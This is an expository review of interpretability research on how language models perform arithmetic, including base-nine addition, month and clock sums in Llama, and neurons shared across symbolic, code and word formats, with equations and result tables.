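*Modular Arithmetic*, the study that found groups of neurons for single digits of the answer, works with open models and needs no replacement network. Its researchers looked for neurons whose activation depends on the pair of digits in one column. For the units column, for example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 belong to the same class, because both contain 7 + 1. They ranked neurons by Fisher score, which in its usual form is

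$$F = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k n_k\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $k$ runs over the digit pairs, $n_k$ is the number of prompts with pair $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is the activation's overall mean. A high score means the activation varies a lot between digit pairs and little within them.

They then ran two sums, such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685, and copied the activations of one group from the second run into the first. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying it should change the answer from 579 to 575. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted answer.

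| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| | subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| | subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| | subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group for addition lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The predicted mixture gained 31 points, the answer in which the tens digit also changed gained 11, and numbers that are no mixture of the two sums gained about 30. Swapping the hundreds group worked better, with the predicted mixture gaining 46 points and unrelated numbers about 25. So the groups mainly affect their own digit, but the intervention also does considerable general damage.

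That is not surprising, because the groups were large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.4% to keep faithfulness high. The researchers also tried seven thresholds for membership and reported the best one for each group, so the figures look somewhat better than they should.

None of these sums involved a carry. In another test, the researchers took 347 + 231 = 578 and copied in the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. This should change the units digit to 2, and if the group also controlled the carry, the answer would become 582. On average, answers without the carry, such as 572, gained far more probability than answers with it. The units group therefore seems to supply only a digit, and the researchers conclude that other components probably handle carries.

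### Three descriptions of one step

Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Lindsey and colleagues each describe one step that finds the last digit of the answer and another that finds its rough size. The table compares the three accounts for 36 + 59.

| | Heuristic neurons | Circles | Digit tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last digit | a modulus-10 rule: "the result ends in 5" | the position of 5 on a circle of period 10 | a stored entry for 6 and 9 |
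| Size | a range rule, such as "between 90 and 99" | a long period, such as 100 | an estimate near 92 |
| What it describes best | when a neuron is active and which answers it raises | how the activations represent numbers | which pair of digits leads to which digit |
| Method | patching and removing neurons, then matching them to rules | fitting waves to activations, then replacing or removing the waves | a replacement network; swapping groups of neurons |
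| Models | Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku; Llama 3, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 |
| Main studies | Nikankin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues; Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues; *Modular Arithmetic* |

For the last digit, one small network can fit all three descriptions. Suppose the two numbers reach the equals sign as Fourier features, and a unit switches on when

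$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10} > 1.9$$

The left side is 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. The unit therefore behaves as a single entry in a digit table, even though its inputs are positions on two circles of period 10. The reverse order, 9 and 6, would need a second unit. Ten such units, one for each ordered pair of digits whose sum ends in 5, can feed one neuron in a later layer. Nikankin and colleagues would label that neuron with the rule "the result ends in 5".

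The descriptions of size are compatible in the same way, though less exactly. A neuron that is active for results near 92 follows a range rule, and a wave of period 100 can drive that neuron for sums below 100.

None of this proves that any model works like the small network. Fu and colleagues found that systems with similar periodic representations can differ completely in what a later layer can extract from those representations. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B show both heuristic neurons and circles, and Llama 3 8B shows both heuristic neurons and digit groups, but no published study appears to have traced all three mechanisms in one model on the same prompts.

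### Where the accounts still disagree

One real difference between the accounts is how the model combines the numbers. A table needs a separate entry for each pair of digits, such as 6 and 9, which makes 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. The Clock algorithm needs no such entries because it adds angles. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, too few for one neuron per entry, so the layer containing them looks more like angle addition than a table. Since Llama's neurons can multiply and the features of Haiku's replacement network can't, the disagreement could come from the models or from the method.

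Damaging parts of a model could show whether it uses a digit table or adds angles. If it uses a table, damaging the entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not in 37 + 58, even though that sum also ends in 5. If it adds angles, its components serve many digit pairs, so damaging one should cause errors across those pairs. The published interventions on the lookup feature cover individual prompts and do not make this comparison.

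The accounts also differ on how the model combines the digits. If Llama 3 8B picked the number nearest to a size estimate, as Haiku seems to, the carry test should often have given the opposite result. With the size still near 578 and a last digit of 2, the nearest candidate is 582, not 572. The average result supports the account in which the model computes each digit separately. But in many pairs the new last digit is within five of the old one, so both methods predict the same answer. Splitting the 200 pairs by that distance would be a better test.

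Anthropic's researchers also found some features in Haiku that fit the circles badly. These features are for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves with a few fixed periods cannot describe them well.

One way to compare the accounts without examining the model's internals is to look at its wrong answers. On a circle of period 10, a small error moves the answer to a neighbouring digit, which changes even to odd or odd to even. If the model also represents separately whether the digit is even, a larger error on the other circles can still leave the answer correctly even or odd. There is no reason to expect either pattern from a faulty entry in a table.

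Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, looked at nearly 17,000 multiplications of one- to four-digit numbers in small open models. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. Random wrong digits would match in parity about 44% of the time. The model's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average, which is consistent with a good estimate of the product's size.

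The pattern fits a circle of period 2, as Bolton and colleagues suggest, but a heuristic neuron for even digits would explain it equally well. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, most errors in the highest columns were off by one. The problems were multiplications, where many partial products contribute to one digit, so the results don't establish how any of the models adds. Counting addition errors the same way would be easy and more relevant.

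### Stored facts inside a general procedure

Written addition depends on remembering the sums of digit pairs. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) splits addition into subtasks that include Base Add, which sums the two digits in a column; Make Carry, which determines whether a column produces a carry; and Use Carry, which adds the carry to the next column. Only Base Add needs the stored sums. The other two allow those sums to be used for numbers of any length. During training on five-digit addition, the loss fell fastest for the units digit, which needs only Base Add.

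Small transformers can learn to combine the parts in this way. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained one on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that the model represents the incoming carry at that space. According to the paper, this finding is compatible with the heuristic neurons in large models, because ordinary training text never required those models to carry systematically.

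These mechanisms therefore combine memorization with computation, so asking whether a model memorizes or computes doesn't distinguish them. A person who adds on paper has memorized 6 + 9 and uses it with a carry to compute 36 + 59. Haiku has memorized the same fact but combines it with an estimate of the sum's size instead of a carry. A system that stores all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has memorized far more and computes nothing. It is more useful to ask how large the stored pieces are, how many problems share each one, and how they are combined.

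Behavioural tests can address some of this if they record which answers a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model had a faulty entry for 6 and 9, it would tend to give the same wrong last digit for 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and other sums whose last digits are 6 and 9. A gap in a store of whole sums would affect one problem, or two if the model stores both orders as one entry. Errors that cluster by digit pair would be evidence of stored digit facts, but they would not show whether the model joins those facts by carrying or by estimating. That difference matters more for longer numbers, because a carry only links neighbouring columns, while an estimate has to stay within five of the whole sum however large it gets.

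## Addition in another base and on a clock

Heuristic neurons, circles and digit tables are all accounts of how models add in base ten. A model with no other mechanisms should fail on base-nine sums in a specific, predictable way.

For 45 + 36 in base nine, the units column gives 5 + 6, which is one nine with two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The next column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, compared with 81 in base ten. For 23 + 45, neither column reaches nine, so nothing carries and the answer is 68 in both bases.

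### How often decimal addition is right in base nine

A base-ten adder is a hypothetical solver that adds in base ten even when the prompt names another base. On base-nine problems, it gets 23 + 45 right and 45 + 36 wrong, because it is right exactly when no column carries in base nine.

For two random two-digit numbers in base nine, the units digits run from 0 to 8. That makes 81 pairs, of which 45 add up to 8 or less. The leading digits run from 1 to 8, which makes 64 pairs, and 28 of them add up to 8 or less. The chance that neither column carries is

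$$\frac{45}{81}\times\frac{28}{64}\approx 0.243$$

A solver that ignores the base gets about 24% of random base-9 sums right. The figure is also 24% in base 8, but it is 16% in base 11 and 3% in base 16, where most two-digit numbers contain a letter.

GPT-4 scored 23.4% on base-nine addition when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues had filtered out the sums that decimal addition gets right, so GPT-4 took the base into account on the sums it answered correctly. The similarity between its score and the score decimal addition would get on unfiltered sums is a coincidence.

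The filter also makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary base-nine sums. If GPT-4 got all the sums without carries right and 23.4% of the others, it would score about 42% on an unfiltered sample. A study without the filter can overstate skill in base nine, because a solver that always adds in base ten would still score 24%.

### The errors that decimal machinery predicts

When a column carries in base nine, it loses nine and passes on a 1, which counts as ten if the result is read as a decimal number. Read that way, the correct answer is higher than the decimal sum by 1 if only the units column carries, by 10 if only the leading column does, and by 11 if both do. On the filtered problems, a model that adds in base ten will therefore be too low by one of these three amounts.

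| Columns that carry in base nine | Example | Base-ten adder | Correct answer | Error | Share of filtered sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units only | 45 + 36 | 81 | 82 | 1 too low | 19% |
| Leading only | 52 + 63 | 115 | 125 | 10 too low | 41% |
| Both | 47 + 58 | 105 | 116 | 11 too low | 39% |

These predictions are much more specific than a drop in accuracy, and the responses Wu and colleagues released are enough to test them. A real model might also mix the two bases. If its digit table stayed decimal but its estimate of size had adapted to base nine, it would answer 115 to 47 + 58, which has the correct leading digits but the decimal last digit. That error would suggest that separate parts of the model supply the size and the last digit.

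Models mostly do better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, and reliance on decimal addition does not by itself explain why. After filtering, decimal addition scores zero in all four bases. Its errors are also larger in base 8 (2, 20 or 22) than in base 9, so if near misses were easier to correct, models should do better in base 9 than in base 8.

Part of the mechanism for decimal addition could favour even bases, though. A carry in base 8 subtracts eight from the column's sum, so the correct last digit has the same parity as in decimal. A carry in base 9 or 11 subtracts an odd number, which reverses the parity. A circle of period 2, or a heuristic neuron for even results, would therefore help in base 8 and hurt in base 9. This is speculative. Wu and colleagues prefer the explanation that bases 8 and 16 are common in text, which fits the scores equally well. Tests in base 14 could distinguish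 the two explanations, because it is even but rare.

### Adding months, weekdays and hours

The studies that identified heuristic neurons, circles and digit tables used decimal sums, so they don't show what these mechanisms do when the prompt names another base. The closest evidence comes from sums that wrap back to the start after a fixed number. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock.

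A model could find the month six months after August in two obvious ways. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles, so a model could start at August and move halfway round the month circle to February. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

The offsets, such as "six months", ran up to two full cycles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first by the size of the offset and then by whether the count passes the end of the cycle.

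| Task | Offset up to one cycle | Offset in the second cycle | Count stays within the cycle | Count passes the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 82 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 51 | 95 | 65 |
| Hours | 97 | 45 | 100 | 61 |

Llama makes almost all its errors on questions that pass the end of the cycle. These scores alone cast doubt on the idea that it adds months by rotating around a circle, because adding four months would then be the same rotation from November as from January, even though only the first passes the end of the year. The scores are not conclusive, since text about intervals that cross the end of a year may be less common.

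### Finding the sum inside the model

To see how Llama combines "six" and "August", Feucht and colleagues used a form of activation patching that swaps only part of an activation. The activation has 4,096 dimensions, and the method, distributed alignment search, looks for a few directions within it that carry one piece of information, such as the month. With $h_o$ for the activation on the prompt being changed and $h_c$ for the activation on another prompt, the new activation is

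$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where the columns of $R$ are the chosen directions. This replaces what $h_o$ contains along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$ until the swap has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the answer December.

Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums. At the last position, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month, day or hour gave the predicted answer on 93–99% of new pairs, and swapping the offset did so on 96–98%. After that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping the result worked instead, in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. Layer 18 therefore does much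 of the combining in all three tasks.

Ordinary addition showed the same change at the same layer, but less cleanly. Swapping one of the two numbers before the MLP worked only 62–64% of the time, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine them. Swapping the result after the MLP worked 97% of the time.

The month circle does not seem to be involved in this step. Probes detected it at the month's token, but at the last position they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the result became available.

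### Moving sums into months and months into sums

A trained $R$ could produce the desired effect without corresponding to anything the model normally uses. The experiments that move activations between tasks are therefore more convincing, because the researchers found the directions for each task separately and did not train them to work across tasks.

In one direction, they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. If Llama adds first and finds the month afterwards, it should answer February whatever the original question was. It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months it did so about as often as it answers ordinary questions correctly. It did not answer "14", so the later layers turned the inserted sum into a month.

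In the other direction, they moved the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Llama then tended to output 14, the sum of 8 and 6. Two questions with the answer March also gave different numbers, with one whose sum was 3 producing 3 and one whose sum was 15 producing 15. This would be hard to explain if layer 18 contained only the month. Across all the month questions, the patch produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, and it never made a month more likely.

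That figure includes cases where the model added 100 to the expected number, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never needs a hundreds digit for months and so does not represent one. A related reason is that the period of every circle they found, from 2 to 100, divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

The clock questions show that Llama adds first and then converts the total to an hour. When the researchers moved activations from the middle layers into an addition problem, Llama output the total before conversion, which can be above 24. With activations from later layers, it output the hour after conversion.

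#### Weekdays

The evidence is messier for weekdays, which have no standard numbering. When the researchers moved a weekday result into a sum, the resulting numbers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They used this numbering for the patches, but in another experiment, numbering Saturday as 0 worked best. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

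The two numberings may be less inconsistent than they look. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 has the same position as 0 on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, the only ones used in that experiment. But the researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, so the weekday patches are weaker evidence than those for months and hours.

### The 28 neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the directions that hold the result. They chose a threshold by eye and found 28 such neurons for ordinary addition. The same method found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

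They measured accuracy with only these neurons active in the layer's MLP, and again with only these neurons set to zero. The table shows the results for offsets of up to one cycle. (The unchanged scores are equal to or slightly below those in the main evaluation.)

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
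| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution on all four tasks. The model also has other ways to get the answer, since its accuracy without these neurons stays well above chance. For ordinary addition, keeping only the 28 caused errors mainly when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

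The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two terms, which helps to explain how a group combines its inputs. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one term depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron of period 5, for example, one term responds to hours divisible by 5 and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. No single neuron gives the answer, but for "four hours after 18:00" the outputs of the period-5 group add up to a vector that points towards 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. This fills in part of the step missing from the account of GPT-J, although in a different model.

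Two neurons distinguish even sums from odd ones. Setting only those two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected from the circles if period 2 helps to separate adjacent numbers.

To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on decimal sums and used them to change the answers to the other questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the position on every circle to that of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for every task, but it required circles ten times their normal size. Results varied widely between questions, and the method largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles. The patches between tasks are stronger evidence that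 Llama forms a sum than the changes to the circles are of how it represents that sum.

### Correct sums behind wrong months

Llama often gets the sum right even when it names the wrong month. For example, to find that twenty months after October is June, the intermediate sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and moved the activations into an ordinary addition problem. The model then output the month question's correct sum in 63% of cases.

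This is close to the success rate for month questions in general, so the sum seems to be about as easy to recover when the final answer is wrong. The remaining 37% may therefore be cases where the patch failed, as it often does, rather than cases where the sum was wrong.

Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for larger ones. Inserting sums from ordinary addition produced a very similar pattern of errors. Llama adds numbers of this size almost perfectly in ordinary addition, so the errors must come mainly from the step that converts a sum into a month.

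That step also does not seem to use a general method for finding remainders. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama "What is (a + b) mod k?", meaning the remainder when a + b is divided by $k$. It did badly for most values of $k$, including 7, 12 and 24. Even with sums as small as those in the other tasks, it did worse than on questions about days, months and hours. Perhaps it has learned associations between particular numbers and months, which would be weaker for numbers that rarely stand for a month. This is a guess, because the researchers did not analyse the conversion.

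Wording also affected accuracy, which fell from 81% to 19% when the same calculation was posed as a question about when a pregnant woman will give birth. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy further, to 13%, so they still contributed. A behavioural test with only that question would have made Llama seem almost unable to add months.

### Adding in base ten and converting the result

Llama's approach to months is an example of a broader strategy of computing in a familiar system and converting the result. For 45 + 36 in base nine, a solver could convert the numbers to 41 and 33 in base ten, add them to get 74, and convert that to 82 in base nine. Skipping the first conversion would give 100 and skipping the last would give 74, so the answer would show which conversion was skipped.

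| Answer | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| 82 | Convert both numbers, add, convert the result |
| 74 | Convert both numbers and add |
| 81 | Add 45 and 36 as decimal numbers |
| 100 | Add 45 and 36 as decimal numbers, then convert 81 to base nine |

The correct answer, 82, is the least informative of the four because a solver that carries at nine also gets it. An answer of 74 would be good evidence that the model understood the base and added correctly.

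This strategy is probably harder to apply to base nine than to months. Llama can associate August with 8 directly, but to convert 45 from base nine to 41 in decimal, it has to calculate 4 × 9 + 5. The familiar decimal value of 45 can also interfere, a problem that doesn't arise with "August". Converting 74 back to base nine requires dividing by nine and keeping the remainder, and Llama does poorly when asked for remainders directly. So if it used this strategy without writing out steps, it could easily compute the right decimal sum but give the wrong base-nine answer.

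Instead of converting the numbers, a model could correct the decimal answer, adding 1 to 81 because the units column carried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a simpler version of this in Gemma-2 9B. In off-by-one addition, every answer is one more than the true sum, and the model has to infer this from examples in the prompt. In an early experiment with four examples per prompt, activation patching highlighted layers 32, 36 and 39 at the last equals sign, and layers 35 and 38 at the answers in the examples. Information about the changed rule therefore seems to move from those answers to the new problem. In base nine, the correction would also depend on which columns carry.

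#### Does a failed conversion show a missing concept of addition?

There is a good case that a wrong final answer doesn't show an inability to add. Someone who reads XLV + XXXVI as 45 + 36, gets 81 and then writes it incorrectly in Roman numerals has a problem with Roman numerals. The quantities and their sum don't depend on how people write them, and any system that adds has to represent them somehow. For twenty months after October, Llama correctly computes 10 + 20 = 30, which suggests that it can add months in this sense, even if it doesn't get to June. It also uses the same neurons for months as for ordinary sums, which is a kind of generality.

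The counterargument is that a general procedure for addition should not have to go through base ten. In column addition, the base determines when to carry and how much to subtract from the column. A model that can add only after converting the problem to base ten has not separated the procedure from its usual base. Wu and colleagues gave the same reply about transposed melodies.

Both arguments seem right, because they use "concept of addition" in different senses. A model can be able to add quantities without having a procedure that works directly in any base. The month results are evidence that Llama can add quantities, at least small ones. A drop in accuracy in base nine is evidence that a model lacks the general procedure, but if failed conversions caused the drop, it would not show that the model was unable to add.

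Researchers could measure the conversion separately by asking the model only to write 74 in base nine. The comprehension check that Wu and colleagues used requires only counting, so a model can pass it without being able to convert. If a model failed at conversion about as often as at base-nine sums, its wrong sums would be little evidence of a problem with addition.

The experiment that patched Llama's activations from month problems into ordinary sums could also be tried with base nine. Researchers would insert the activations after layer 18 for 45 + 36 in base nine into an ordinary decimal sum. An output of 81 would mean that Llama had added the numerals as if they were decimal, and 74 would mean that it had converted them to decimal first. An output of 82 would mean that it had already accounted for the base by that layer, either by carrying at nine or by correcting the decimal result.

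## The same sum in symbols, words and code

Changing the number base alters the calculation a model has to do. Other tests keep the calculation the same and change only its presentation, for example by turning "13 × 6" into a question about six boxes of 13 pens. If a model gets only one version right, it may have misread the other or miscalculated it, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

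### How much presentation still matters

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which changes the names and numbers in school word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. According to the summary in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), accuracy differed by up to 15% between the original and changed problems, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65%. Only the new names and irrelevant clauses keep the arithmetic the same, because new numbers require a new calculation.

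Kutakh repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 1,000 pairs of problems. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.6%. The model went from right to wrong on 18 pairs and from wrong to right on five. The pairs came from far fewer original problems (one appeared 11 times), so a few awkward ones may account for much of the drop. When the model instead wrote a Python program for each problem and a computer ran it, accuracy still fell by 1.7 points. The computer does the arithmetic perfectly, so most of those errors must come from translating the text into a program.

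Scores can drop further on harder problems. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the problems of AIME 2026, an American school competition, without changing their quantities or answers. A model with 375 billion parameters fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and one with 7 billion fell from 80% to 70%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so these drops amount to one and three problems, respectively.

Small open models, the kind whose internals researchers usually study, are much more sensitive. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested three such models on 677 GSM8K problems. Llama-3-8B went from right to wrong on 23.5% of problems when the characters' names changed, and on 43.8% when the number format changed, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". These rates don't count problems that went from wrong to right, so they overstate the net loss of accuracy.

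### One multiplication in three formats

Naganna and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences inside three Llama models. They wrote each calculation in three ways, as a symbolic equation, a line of Python code and a short word problem, and the model had to answer immediately with one token. The differences were largest for multiplication. The table gives the percentage correct out of 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000.

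| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

All three models do best with code, but whether words or symbols are harder depends on the model. The smallest model does more than twice as well with words as with symbols, so a test that uses only symbols is not a neutral measure of how well a model multiplies.

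Llama-3-8B can do most of the multiplications that it gets wrong in words or symbols when they are written as code. It fails on 875 problems in words and 621 in symbols, but on only 78 in code. It must therefore solve in code at least 797 of the 875 and at least 543 of the 621.

### The shared neurons

To find out whether the formats use the same neurons, Naganna and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards separately for each format. Patching every neuron individually would take too long, so they first estimated the effects from gradients:

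$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activation on a different prompt, and $m$ is the quantity that patching would change. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true. They therefore actually patched the top 2,000 candidates in each layer and kept the top 200. The shared set consists of the neurons on the lists for all three formats.

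For Llama-3-8B, the shared set has 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operation, or about 50 per layer. If the three lists of 200 were unrelated, they would share less than one neuron on average across all 16 layers.

Two experiments tested whether the shared neurons matter. The first kept these neurons and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons in these layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness (the circuit's share of the model's support for the right answer) came close to the full model's with roughly 100–500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more. The second experiment replaced only the shared neurons' activations with their averages, and faithfulness fell quickly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

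Naganna and colleagues conclude that, within the late MLP layers, the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient for arithmetic. The restriction to those layers matters because both tests left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so whatever converts a problem about six boxes of 13 pens into 13 × 6 was still working. Both tests also used only prompts that the model answers correctly, as did the original search for heuristic neurons.

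A neuron could be important in all three formats and still respond to different patterns in each. To check this, the researchers ran the algorithm that labels heuristic neurons on each format separately. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same rule types in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations, compared with 1–5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

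Requiring an exact match is strict, because one neuron can have several labels. A more lenient measure takes the number of rule types a neuron has in both of two formats and divides it by the number it has in either. This averaged 0.75, but for multiplication even shuffled labels gave 0.57. The comparison also uses types of rule, not the rules themselves, so a neuron for results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 450 in code would count as a match. The results therefore support the claim that neurons function somewhat consistently across formats, most clearly for addition, but not that each neuron does the same job in every format.

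### Repairing a failed answer

One experiment used calculations that Llama-3-8B gets right in one format and wrong in another. For example, if the model answered 13 × 6 correctly in code but not in symbols, the researchers would run both prompts and copy the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the code run into the symbol run. They would then check whether the model answered 78.

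Patching about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. Patching also repaired 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, while copying from code gave more variable results. Patching random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues infer that failures in one format occur mainly because a shared circuit is in a different activation state, not because the model uses a separate circuit.

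The repairs show that neurons active in one format can supply an answer in another, which overlap alone would not establish. They are much weaker evidence about why the model failed. In the successful code run, the late neurons raise the score of 78, and copying their activations into the symbol run raises it there too. In the symbol run, the model could have lost one of the numbers, chosen the wrong operation or miscalculated, and the same patch would repair any of these failures by bringing in the finished answer.

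The position of the patched layers makes this likely. In the same study, probes could read the answer in more than half of cases from layer 19 onward, in all three formats. The patches covered layers 16 to 31, so 13 of the 16 patched layers are at or after that point.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, show what a patch at this depth can do when the numbers differ. They took a word problem that amounts to 5 + 3 and copied its activations at the last position, one layer at a time, into a problem that amounts to 11 − 7. The result depended on the layer:

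- At layers 13 and 14, the patch raised the probability of 18, which is 11 + 7. It had transferred the addition but not the numbers.
- At layers 15 and 16, the numbers 5 and 3 began to arrive as well, and the probability of 18 fell.
- By layer 18, the model gave 8, the answer to the other problem.

So a late patch in Llama-3-8B can bring in a finished answer, even one that is wrong for the new problem. In the month experiments, Llama likewise gave a month question's sum as the answer to an unrelated addition. Cheng and colleagues replaced a layer's entire output, while Naganna and colleagues replaced selected neurons in many layers, so the two interventions could work differently. But Naganna and colleagues selected those neurons for their effect on the answer, so the neurons are good candidates for carrying it.

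Naganna and colleagues describe a control that uses activations from a calculation with different numbers. It could settle whether the activations carry the answer, but their results discuss only the matching numbers and the random neurons. Random neurons are a poor substitute because they would not carry the answer either. If activations from 12 × 7 in code made the model answer 84 to "13 × 6 =", they would be carrying the answer. If the model answered 78, they would be restoring some general state that lets it finish its own calculation, and the researchers' explanation would be much stronger.

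*Fragile Reasoning* offers an indirect comparison. Han and colleagues took problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong after a change of name or number format and copied in activations from the original version of each problem, which repaired 43 of 60 failures. They also tried adding the average difference between original and altered prompts, which cannot contain the answer to a particular problem, and this repaired only 27 of 222. The gap is what we would expect if much of the first method's success came from copying in the answer, although an average may also be too crude to correct for a change whose effect varies from problem to problem.

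The repairs for Llama-3-8B were also all made on symbolic prompts. An explanation of the model's failures would be most useful for word problems, where it does worst at multiplication.

### How the numbers arrive

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier stage, in which attention brings the numbers to the last position. The researchers reduced Llama-3-8B to a much simpler network. In this network, no token receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt up to layer 14. At layers 15 and 16, the last position can receive information from all the others, and after layer 16 it receives no more from them.

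The difficult part is blocking information early on without destroying everything else. For a token $x_t$, the researchers replaced its activation after the first $L$ layers with an average over other prompts that contain the same token in the same place:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[m(x', t, L)\big]$$

Here $m(x', t, L)$ is the activation at position $t$ when the model reads prompt $x'$. In "47 + 38 =", the token 38 keeps its own value and the general effect of being in an addition problem, but loses any information about the earlier 47.

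The table shows the full model's accuracy on different wordings and the share of its correct answers that the reduced network also gets right, both in percent.

| Wording | Addition: full model | Addition: kept | Subtraction: full model | Subtraction: kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare equation | 96.2 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| "The sum/difference of ..." | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
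| Question and answer | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| "If you add/subtract ..." | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 90.5 |
| Story about cookies | 99.8 | 0.5 | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Python program | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 2.0 |

The reduced network handles plain descriptions of a sum but fails almost completely on stories and programs. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand the text in those prompts. For example, the Python prompt sets `a` and `b` to the two numbers and then prints `a + b`. The model may have to link the value 47 to the later `a` before anything reaches the last position, and the reduced network blocks that step.

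This is compatible with the shared neurons, since the formats can differ in how the numbers reach the last position and still use many of the same neurons afterwards. But it weakens the conclusion that failures between formats come from one shared circuit in different states, because part of the route to that circuit depends on the format. Naganna and colleagues leave the routing for future work.

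The table also gives a reason not to treat equal accuracy as evidence of an identical mechanism. The full Llama-3-8B model adds almost perfectly in "The sum of ..." and in the cookie story, but a network that is sufficient for the first is useless for the second.

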